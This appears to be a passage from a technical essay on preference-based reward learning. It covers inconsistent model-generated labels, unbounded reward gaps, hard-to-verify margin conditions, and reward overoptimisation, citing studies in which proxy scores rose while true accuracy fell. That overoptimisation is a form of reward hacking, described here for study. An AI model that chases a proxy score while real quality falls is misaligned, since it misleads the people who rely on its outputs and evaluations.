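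Labels from language models may be less consistent. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested strong stochastic transitivity and found significant violations ($p<0.01$) for every combination of model and dataset. In one moral dilemma, gpt-oss-20b chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman over the athlete.

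A test that finds no violation is weak support for transitivity, because a test on a small dataset would usually find none even if transitivity were false. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (2026) points out that existing tests typically take transitivity as the null hypothesis, and proposes a test designed to verify its weakest form.

### The range has no upper limit in the data

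Scores from 1 to 10 have a range known in advance, but with comparisons, unanimous verdicts make the best-fitting reward gap infinite. Statistical software often avoids this with a correction. Xing, for example, adds half a win to each side, which gives a finite gap that depends only on the number of verdicts.

| Unanimous verdicts | Gap is at least (95% confidence) | Gap after the correction | Gap is at most |
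|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 3.0 | No limit |
| 100 | 3.5 | 5.3 | No limit |
| 1,000 | 5.8 | 7.6 | No limit |

Data can refute a bound on the range of rewards but can never confirm it. The largest log odds in Xing's Arena data are close to 1.8, which corresponds to a win rate of 86%. This is hard to reconcile with rewards in $[0,1]$, which cap win rates at 73%, even though the Arena figures average over many prompts.

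### Is the margin condition verifiable?

Luo and colleagues' margin condition limits how often the best response to a prompt nearly ties with a rival. Under Bradley–Terry, the best response is the one with the highest reward, so the condition depends on the unknown reward function. Luo and colleagues nevertheless contrast it with assumptions about that function, calling it "practical and verifiable through estimated winning probabilities".

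Picking the winner and estimating its win rate from the same verdicts exaggerates the margin. Suppose that, for every prompt, raters are equally likely to prefer either of two responses, and each pair is compared ten times. The response that wins more often will have an average observed win rate of 62%, even though its true rate is 50%. With a single verdict per pair, every winner has an observed win rate of 100%. A developer can avoid this bias by using half the verdicts to pick the winner and the other half to estimate its win rate.

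The condition is still hard to check at small margins. A hundred verdicts on a pair measure its win rate to within about 5 percentage points, but the condition must hold for every threshold $t$ down to zero. It also contains an unspecified constant $c$. With $\alpha=1/2$ and $c=20$, the condition allows any pattern of margins above 5 points, so these data could never contradict it. Data can test the condition for a stated $\alpha$ and $c$, over a short list of responses and a limited range of margins, but can't verify it for all the responses a language model might write.

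### What a fall in true reward shows

The historical case of overoptimisation comes from 2023 experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who used a fixed reward model in place of human raters so that they could measure "true" reward directly. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, true reward in these experiments first rose like the square root of the KL divergence and then declined. The earlier best-of-$N$ experiments on school mathematics followed the same pattern.

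Two studies report that performance fell during training on other kinds of reward. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a model trained on scores from written rubrics reached 31.2% on a separate medical benchmark after about 240 steps. It averaged 28.2% over steps 400 to 600, although the estimated score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the true score fell 22 points from its peak. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), training on legal reasoning lowered accuracy on 320 held-out examples by 43 percentage points. The model went from right to wrong on 141 of them and from wrong to right on 4.

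The legal study also shows how easily a reader can misjudge distance from the reference policy. Between steps 15 and 45, accuracy on 84 examples fell from 50% to 33%, while the logged KL divergence rose from 0.0009 to 0.007. These KL figures are probably averages per token. If they were for whole answers, Pinsker's inequality would limit the change in accuracy to about 8 points, apart from sampling noise.

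Because a guarantee depends on all its assumptions, regret above the bound is strong evidence that at least one of them is false, but it doesn't identify which. A fall in true reward doesn't necessarily mean that any assumption is false. In the first three-response example, coverage was so poor that the guarantee could not rule out the loss of 0.8.

Experiments with an artificial true reward can eliminate some explanations for a decline in that reward. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, one reward model supplied every label, so the preferences could not be cyclic. But the response with the higher reward always won, so no Bradley–Terry model with a finite reward range could describe the labels. Insufficient data, poor coverage, misspecification and failed optimisation also remain possible causes of the decline.

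*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* varied the amount of data. A 70-billion-parameter reward model labelled up to 300,000 comparisons, and models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from them. The highest true reward that best-of-$N$ reached, for $N$ up to 8,192, grew roughly like $\sqrt{\log M}$ for $M$ comparisons. This also held when labels followed Bradley–Terry exactly, with about a third of them differing from the noiseless ones. Each prompt always had 300 comparisons, so the number of prompts grew with the dataset, from 2 to 1,000. The improvement could therefore come from less noise, better coverage of prompts, or both.

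To find the cause of a failure, a developer has to change one thing at a time. For example, if optimisation has settled on an overrated response C, collecting many new labels for C and refitting the model would distinguish between several explanations.

| Cause | Estimate for C after refitting | Further check |
|---|---|---|
| C was missing from the data | Becomes accurate | None needed |
| The network can't represent the true reward | May stay too high | A larger network fits better |
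| Training stopped at a poor fit | May stay too high | The same network fits better from another start |
| Raters overrate C | Stays high and matches the labels | An expert or a program checks C |
| No single reward exists | Depends on C's opponents | Comparisons form inconsistent loops |

The absence of a fall proves little. A reward model that overrates every response by the same amount is inaccurate but, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes, it ranks responses perfectly, so stronger selection does no harm. Conversely, a dangerous model can look good under mild optimisation. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three responses:

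| Response | Probability under reference policy | True quality | Estimated reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Under the reference policy, the estimate correlates with true quality at 0.88. But picking the response with the highest estimate always selects the worst one, lowering average quality from 0.74 to 0.40.

*Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (Choi, Nam and Lee, 2026) offers a more informative check than correlation. It uses repeated human ratings to forecast the gain in quality at KL divergence $d$ as $A\sqrt d+Bd$, where $A$ measures how well estimated reward tracks quality overall and $B$ corrects for how the gain changes as optimisation concentrates on high estimates. On held-out items from several datasets, this forecast was more accurate than one using $A$ alone.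 In one test with actual DPO training, the gain was about half that of the idealised policy at the same divergence.

For the three responses above, the formula predicts a gain of 0.061 at $d=0.1$, and the exact gain is 0.059. The forecast is accurate, but it does not predict the later collapse. Choi and colleagues forecast only for divergences up to 0.1, whereas always giving the third response has a divergence of 3.9.
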